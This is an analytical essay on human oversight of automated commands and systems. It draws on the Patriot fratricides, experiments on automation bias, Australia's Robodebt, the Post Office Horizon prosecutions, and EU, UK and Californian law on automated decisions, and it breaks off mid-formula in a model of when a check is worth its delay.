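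An officer who dismissed every alarm from this system would be right 999 times in a thousand and would miss every attack. Petrov's one correct judgment is therefore weak evidence that he, or anyone else in his position, could tell a real attack from a false alarm.

A separate warning system would help much more than a sceptical temperament. In this example, each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, the detection rate of 0.99 divided by the false alarm rate of 0.001. One alarm raises the odds from one in a million to about one in a thousand. If a second, equally accurate system also sounds an alarm, the odds become roughly even, and an alarm from a third system makes an attack about 99.9 per cent likely.

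This multiplication works only if the systems make their mistakes independently. All five launch warnings Petrov received came from one system, and a reflection that could cause one false warning could cause several. If he had counted them as five independent pieces of evidence, he would have been almost certain that an attack had begun.

### One minute to decide

Two decades later, US soldiers operating Patriot batteries in the invasion of Iraq had less time than Petrov and more reason to trust their machine. Patriot batteries shoot down missiles and aircraft from the ground. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

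The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the crew. The battery sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The unanswered query was a poor check because the computer had already counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The Tornado didn't reply because its answering equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

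Other evidence existed, but the crew could not access it. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they had no full picture of the aircraft around them. The inquiry thought they would otherwise have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also criticised the computer's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq might have used.

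The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot a false alarm. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile may be killed by it. US investigators found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That was fair to the soldiers, who had followed their rules. They could have held fire, but they had almost no information that would have justified doing so.

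### The second look that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators alert. On 2 April the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error later traced to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so the order set off a launch. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

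In US Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. This differs from Hawley's account on whether anyone meant to fire. If Hawley is right, the human check failed because the order that prepared the launchers also removed the only barrier to firing, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

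There had been warning signs. The AI Incident Database reproduces an article quoting a reporter named Riggs, who described operators at a Patriot command post staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Operators had been seeing what looked like incoming missiles but were really friendly aircraft or nothing at all.

The Patriot's record in Iraq is a real example of the rare-event problem. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights. The Patriot mistakenly engaged friendly aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 flights. But Hawley counts only 11 Patriot engagements in all, so nearly one in five was a mistake. The board found that the largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited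 to airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A second reviewer may catch false commands that the first one misses. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of false commands, and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) will get past both.

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects them both, such as a faulty radar. The shared cause makes both miss 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, of false commands. Each reviewer also misses another 8 per cent for separate reasons, so both miss a further 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.64 per cent. Both reviewers therefore miss about 2.6 per cent of false commands, more than two and a half times the figure from the simple calculation.

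A third reviewer with the same weakness would reduce this only to about 2.05 per cent, and no number of extra reviewers could bring it below 2 per cent. With only two reviewers, halving the share of misses that have a common cause would reduce the figure to about 1.8 per cent. One way to do this is to give one of them a different source of data.

Reviewers can also mislead each other. According to Central Command, one Patriot battery reported the F/A-18 as a missile and the command centre agreed. A second battery nearer the front then reported a missile too. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Three groups had reviewed the track, but they used the same kind of radar and software and knew that others had seen a missile. If radar interference was the cause, as Hawley says, their agreement may have added almost no evidence that the threat was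 real. A second reviewer is more useful if they reach a conclusion before hearing the first reviewer's.

### How readily do reviewers defer?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to follow a wrong instruction or to overlook a problem because no alarm sounded. Experiments can measure it more precisely than accident inquiries can, because researchers know which answers were right.

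Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to identify targets in a simulated drone war. They saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

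In the first experiment, the 135 participants switched their answers in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In the second, the 423 online participants switched in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The robot's appearance made little difference, and people switched in 65.1 per cent of cases even when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box.

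These participants had time to think and were completely free to refuse, but they had no separate evidence, because the symbol had gone and they had only a doubtful memory of it. They were more likely to switch when they had been unsure to begin with, and they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Switching was a mistake because the robot's advice was random, but it was not plainly unreasonable. Nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they could not learn that the advice was random. In the first experiment, a perfect adviser would have contradicted people about 28 per cent of the time, or three or four times in 12 rounds. The robot contradicted them about six times, which participants would have found hard to recognise as a bad sign without knowing their own error rate.

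The experiments also had no human adviser, so they can't show how much of the effect was due to the machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, a target identification task with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was closer to what its reliability justified.

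Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI helped the cadets, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers from a single American academy, while the public came from countries as different as Sweden and China, so training was not the only difference between the groups. A survey that took a median of 12 minutes also can't reproduce the experience of facing a missile that appears to be heading for you.

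Reviewers may do better at work they know. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing their real work showed a much weaker bias, but expertise doesn't remove it. A review of medical studies, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found that faulty decision software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26 per cent.

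Counting the decisions people change is a more reliable test of whether they defer than asking them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant wrote about following the robot blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. They may have been right about themselves, but people can also come up with their own reasons for a decision after a machine has suggested it.

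### Why good machines make poor reviewers

A reviewer's job becomes harder as the machine improves. If one command in 10,000 is false and a reviewer sees 50 a day, a false one will arrive about once every 200 working days. On all the other days, approving everything will be correct. A US general described this problem with Patriot to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

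Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He says a highly automated system operated by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The Army had cut its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot seemed to perform well. After 2003 it taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

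Poor preparation also contributed to a loss in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was accompanying and narrowly missed another. The Navy's investigation blamed a rapid series of errors and a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

Teaching reviewers to distrust machines would not solve this, because a reviewer who refuses too readily is as dangerous as one who never refuses. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Kahn and colleagues say, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that reading under extreme stress.

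### Reviewers who caught mistakes

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are one of the better examples of effective review. They decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with help from a tool that scores families. A 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The staff make such decisions every day and know what the caller has alleged, so they are much closer to an independent check than someone who sees only a score.

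Asking reviewers to decide before they see a machine's advice can also help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people then rely less on the advice. This can't be enough by itself, because Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first and then abandoned most of the answers that the robot disputed. Deciding first probably helps more when reviewers can recheck evidence, such as a document or a measurement, than when they have only a faint memory.

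The same summary suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easier than solving the problem from scratch. Otherwise, they can make people trust the machine more. A reviewer can check a debt notice that lists the payslips behind its total, but a paragraph describing how the software estimates income may only sound authoritative.

Refusing should also take no more work than approving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort. People who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. An approval screen with one button for "yes" and a long form for "no" would therefore produce more approvals, regardless of whether the commands were good. More time may also help, but *Stuck on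 Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed.

### Does human oversight excuse bad systems?

If review works only under such conditions, a rule that merely requires a human reviewer could do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. He argues that most evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. London police, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk assessment software, but often to detain people it recommended releasing, and their overrides are harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

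Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes faulty systems acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's Supreme Court recognised that COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, might be inaccurate or biased. It still let judges use the scores in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and received a written list of concerns. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that does not affect the sentence, and that if it does affect the sentence, the judge's discretion is a doubtful protection. Oversight also shifts the blame for mistakes from the officials who chose the system to the person who approved the decision.

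The Patriot cases support his argument more strongly than courtroom evidence alone could. US rules required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in Hawley's experience officials thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" met that requirement. Having a crew at the controls made it easier to accept overly broad classification criteria and a missing data link, though the crew could not fix either problem within a minute.

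Green's evidence is less persuasive about commands that a reviewer can check against facts. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and a judge can't look up the answer. But an official can compare a debt with payslips or telephone the military about a missile. The Allegheny result, which Green cites, also suggests that reviewers with their own information can catch errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as first a problem of organisational design and only then one of interface design, which fits the failures in Iraq better than operator carelessness does.

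The two positions are closer than they appear, because Green does not want to abolish human review. He proposes that an agency justify in writing its use of an algorithm and the oversight it plans, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could start using the algorithm. This could delay useful systems, and evidence from one office may not apply to another. But it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is better able to test its reviewers than the people affected by their decisions are.

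An agency could test reviewers by secretly mixing false commands into their ordinary work, with a safeguard to stop any they approved from taking effect. If they rejected all of 30 such commands, the agency could be about 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than one in ten of that kind. It would also have to count how many genuine commands they blocked or delayed. The test might show that reviewers add nothing when they have only a minute to decide. The agency would then have to improve the system or stop using it, because having a person approve its commands would not make them safer.

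## What does the law require of automated commands?

Under a scheme known as Robodebt, Australia's welfare department stopped checking many debts itself and left the people who received its demands to find the mistakes. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019, and the department wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to the broadcaster SBS. They had a legal right to appeal the whole time. Many countries' laws let people contest an automated command, but Robodebt suggests that this right protects relatively few of them unless the originator also has to show that the command is valid.

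### How averaging produced a debt

The Department of Human Services wanted to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office had an annual figure. When the two did not match, the department's software could divide the annual figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and treat the result as the person's real earnings in each.

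For example, a woman might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and live on a benefit of $550 a fortnight for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit. The software spreads her $26,000 in earnings evenly over the year, as $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, then by that calculation she should have received only $100 a fortnight. She gets a demand for the difference over 13 fortnights, $5,850, although she owes nothing.

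Averaging income is accurate only for people whose pay hardly changes, and people who move on and off benefits rarely have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, warned about this in 2017. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

The department asked people to confirm or correct their income online. Anyone who disagreed with the figures needed payslips or bank records, sometimes from many years earlier, and the department used the average if no such evidence arrived. In practice, this made people disprove the debt, although a creditor normally has to prove that a debt exists. Before Robodebt, staff had often checked income independently by asking employers for payroll records.

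A recipient could ask the department to reconsider a debt and then appeal to a tribunal, which could cancel it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme continued. Each decision settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal these losses to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the tribunal kept rejecting the method. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato had no lawful basis, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone.

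### The findings and the compensation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded in 2023 that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes her calling the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would not comply with the law. The false debts therefore came from software working as officials had designed it, not from a bug.

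Holmes had expected to learn how such a "patently unreliable methodology" became government policy. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, she writes that she was startled by the many other ways the scheme failed the public. She recommended that the government tell people in plain language when it automates decisions, give them a clear way to seek review, and publish its software's rules so that outside experts can test them. Publishing the rules would have helped with Robodebt, because anyone who saw the averaging rule could have worked out that it would fail for people with irregular pay. A briefing by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also records her view that politicians shape attitudes to welfare and should stop setting taxpayers against recipients, which no rule about automated decisions could achieve.

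Compensation has been slow. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports that the first class action settlement, in 2020, was worth A$1.8 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts. Victims received only about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The victims' law firm, Gordon Legal, appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account.

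The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides $475 million in compensation, and up to $73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. Victims had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim, a deadline given in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). About 125,000 registered, so the average payment will be around $3,800. According to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, Gordon Legal expected to start paying before the end of 2026, about a decade after many of the debts were raised. People who missed the deadline can't claim from the new fund, which is harsh on victims who may have had good reason to ignore official letters about Robodebt.

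### The presumption that a computer works

In Britain, people went to prison because of false figures from Horizon, accounting software made by Fujitsu that the Post Office installed in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the money. A false shortfall was in effect an automated demand for payment, and many people who could not explain one were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. The average number per year rose more than sixfold. So large a rise was a reason to suspect the software, although a better accounting system might also have caught more thieves.

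Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it was working, according to the Expert Witness Institute. That was hard for a sub-postmaster to show, because she could see only her own branch's figures, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of known faults. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to properly investigate the reliability of the Horizon software and to disclose what it knew.

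Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to put the burden on anyone using computer evidence to show that the system was working properly, until Parliament repealed it in 2000, according to Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* blames the present rule on incorrect conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform.

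But restoring section 69 might not have saved many sub-postmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. By that standard, the Post Office could perhaps have called an employee to testify that Horizon seemed reliable. A duty to hand over fault records would have helped more, because a defendant's expert could have compared known faults with the missing money.

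In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about reform. It wanted any new rule to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. The exclusion is practical, because routine cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. But the distinction would be hard to apply to a system like Horizon, which recorded transactions and also calculated how much money a branch should have. A fault in either process could create a false shortfall.

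In February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, said that work was under way to bring the issue of the UK's legal presumption that computer evidence is reliable to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. That month the legal charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). In a House of Lords debate on 10 March, a peer complained that the law still contained "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

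A defendant can contest computer evidence at trial by producing signs of a fault, and can seek an acquittal, or appeal if the signs emerge later. Ordinary appeals were too slow for most Horizon victims, so Parliament passed an act on 24 May 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. Someone convicted because of a fault in a less well-known program would have to appeal individually.

### When a score is itself a decision

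European Union law restricts some automated decisions before they are made, so people don't have to rely only on appealing afterwards. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents.

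A court case involving SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts, tested how far this protection extends. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision about her, because its clients decided whom to lend to.

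In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and this calculation was automated. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score also affected OQ significantly. SCHUFA, which calculated the score, had argued that only the lender made a decision. Had the court agreed, OQ would have had no one to ask for an explanation, because the lender generally would not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, could say that it had decided nothing.

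The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA could therefore lawfully produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applied. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The law is less clear when a score has a weaker influence. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a low score almost always led to refusal, and it did not set a percentage above which a lender counts as drawing strongly on the score. A bank that examined payslips and lent to half of its applicants with low scores would have a much better argument that its staff made the decisions. But a bank could not avoid the rule by having an employee sign a refusal for every low score, because it would still be drawing strongly on the score.

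In 2025 the same court ruled, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. People can complain to that authority, sue the company and claim damages. The authority can order the company to stop and can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

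In Europe, a scheme like Robodebt would probably have fallen under Article 22, because a debt notice has legal effects. A government could have automated such notices only under a law with suitable safeguards, and the judges in the SCHUFA case said that these must include measures to minimise errors and correct inaccuracies. The government would therefore have had a duty to guard against invalid debts before anyone complained. Enforcing that duty would still have required an authority willing to act against its own government, and several Australian oversight bodies looked into Robodebt without stopping it.

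### Britain's more permissive rule

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles. The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The stricter restriction still applies to significant decisions that use special category data, such as information about a person's health, ethnicity or religion, according to Chambers and Partners' *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

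A UK organisation that makes a significant automated decision, such as rejecting a loan application, must give the person information about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rights are much the same as in the EU. The main difference is that an EU organisation needs one of the three exceptions before it can automate such a decision, while a UK organisation usually needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, along with the safeguards.

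The difference may be small for lenders, since they can often argue that automation is necessary for a contract. It matters more for a company like SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores and so can't easily use that exception. British courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, because the Court of Justice gave it after Britain left the EU.

Under the new articles, a decision still counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so an organisation can't avoid the safeguards by having someone click "approve". The regulator has been working out what "meaningful" requires. It consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Since 19 June, the law has also required organisations to have a procedure for data protection complaints. Anyone still dissatisfied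 can go to the regulator or to court.

Robodebt is the best argument against the British approach. Supporters of that approach can reasonably argue that most automated decisions are correct, and that a ban slows down useful services to prevent a minority of errors. But safeguards that people have to invoke help only those who realise that a decision is wrong and have the time and records to say so. Under Robodebt, Australia demanded money from the people least able to do this.

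### The power to disregard or stop an AI system

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, scoring people's credit and screening job applicants. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

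Article 14 requires that these overseers be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and can disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also have a "stop" button or a similar way to halt the system safely. In effect, overseers may refuse a command at any point without first proving it wrong.

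A requirement to make people aware of automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can know that a machine makes mistakes and still defer to it, as the experiments on human review showed. The powers to disregard and stop the system are more concrete, because an inspector can check whether a stop button exists and whether employees are penalized for using it.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with suitable competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Both may rely on the same blurred photograph, because the article does not require a second source of evidence. If the rule is deemed disproportionate, EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the most likely to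 detain someone because of a false match.

A person affected by a decision can't use Article 14 to refuse it. Other parts of the Act let anyone complain to the authority that supervises the market, and let people affected by many high-risk decisions demand an explanation of the AI system's role. Companies that break the rules on oversight can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

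None of these duties applied to high-risk systems in 2026. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machinery and medical devices, the amending law postponed the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

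Robodebt's averaging, which divided a year's income by 26, might not have counted as AI under the EU AI Act. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The GDPR would cover the averaging because Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind, so the older law may offer more protection against simple software that makes mistakes on a large scale.

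### Drivers dismissed by software

An automated command can end a worker's income within minutes. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud, and the drivers used the GDPR to challenge the company in Amsterdam, where it has its international headquarters. In the first case, in February 2021, a court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers. Uber had not appeared, so the court ruled by default without testing the drivers' claims.

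Uber did defend itself in a second case, saying that two members of a specialist risk team had to agree before it deactivated anyone. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was enough human involvement to take the decisions outside Article 22. In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court found that software had made deductions from drivers' earnings without human intervention. Article 22 therefore covered those deductions, and the court ordered Ola to explain them.

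The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the Uber ruling in April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, and it ordered the company to explain how it had reached the decisions. That October the district court ruled that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for not giving two drivers enough information. The drivers could contest their dismissal and obtain an explanation, but they had to do so while no longer working for Uber, and the case took years.

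The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to apply that protection earlier. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also employ enough competent people to oversee its software, give them the authority to override it, and not punish them for doing so.

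A driver or courier, whether employed or self-employed, can ask for a person to explain a decision and can request a review of it. The platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the driver's or courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate compensation. Two weeks is much faster than a court case, but it is still a long wait for someone who lives on each week's earnings.

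EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments, so a driver generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has done so.

### California's law on automated dismissal

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated management in 2025. According to HR Dive, he objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even innocuous tools. He signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described SB 947 as the first such law in the nation.

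Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the result. The employer may not use the result if that person can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The law's weak point is that a reviewer may corroborate a result with the same data that produced it, instead of with personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. Suppose a warehouse's scanner loses its connection every afternoon and the software reports that a worker has stopped working. A reviewer who checks the scanner's records will find the same gaps and confirm the mistake, while one who asks the shift supervisor would probably learn that the worker was there. The first reviewer would still comply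 with the law, despite not having checked the result independently.

At the time of the decision, the employer must give the employee a written notice disclosing that it relied primarily on software, confirming that a human corroborated the result, and naming someone to contact. The employee can then ask for a meaningful description of their data that the system used. But the law doesn't require the employer to hear an appeal or to suspend the dismissal in the meantime.

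Employees also can't sue under this law themselves. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a right to sue before the final vote. They also replaced a right to a copy of the last 12 months of data with a right to a description. An employee has to persuade the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. Once either shows that an employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records, a protection the Horizon defendants lacked.

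The penalty is $500 for each violation, which a large employer could treat as a minor expense. The threat of a lawsuit may deter employers more, because the commissioner can seek temporary relief while investigating, and courts can award punitive damages and legal fees. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from automated management. The law may not cover gig drivers, because legislators changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to deactivated accounts.

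### Promises about nuclear weapons

Legal limits on automated commands are weakest for nuclear weapons, where a false command would do the most damage. No treaty requires a person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits which countries may have them but contains no rule about automating their use. The laws of war restrict what anyone may attack, whether or not software helped choose the target, but they don't expressly require a human to make the launch decision.

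Governments have made political commitments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A later government could abandon any of these commitments without breaking a treaty, and no inspector or court can verify or enforce them.

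The commitments also cover different stages. Biden and Xi referred only to the decision to use the weapons, while the 2022 American policy includes the information that leads to that decision. The false alarm that Petrov dismissed in 1983 arose at that earlier stage. If software wrongly reported an attack and nobody questioned the report, a president with full control over the decision could still order a launch because of the error.

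The United States has put a small part of its policy into statute. In a defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear orders requires positive human actions. Only Congress can repeal that declaration, which makes it more durable than a joint statement by two leaders, but it creates no offence and gives nobody a right to sue. A 2023 bill would have gone further by banning federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

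The American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and no other official has a legal veto. The officers who carry out the order authenticate it, which confirms that it came from the president but not that the reasons for it are correct. Military law requires them to refuse a clearly unlawful order. In 2017 General John Hyten, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said that he would tell the president if an order was illegal. But an order based on a false warning might look lawful, and an officer would have only minutes to decide whether to refuse it and could face a court martial for refusing.

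## How can an override channel be limited and still work in time?

A welfare department can take months to check a debt before demanding payment, while an officer who doubts a launch order has minutes and an airline pilot has seconds. Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how often the commands are correct, how much harm a false one would do and how quickly a correct one loses its value. Some limits, such as restricting an official's account to one county, add almost no delay, so even the fastest channels can use them.

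### When does a check pay?

Let *p* be the chance that a command is correct, *B* the benefit of obeying a correct command at once, and *H* the harm of obeying a false one. A check takes *t* seconds, stops a share *c* of false commands, and blocks a share *f* of correct ones. Each second of delay reduces the benefit of a correct command by *k*.

On average, the check saves (1 − *p*)*cH*, the harm from the false commands it stops. It costs *p*[*fB* + (1 − *f*)*kt*], which is the lost benefit of the right commands it blocks plus the delay to those it lets through. It is worth making when

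(1 − *p*)*cH* > *p*[*fB* + (1 − *f*)*kt*].

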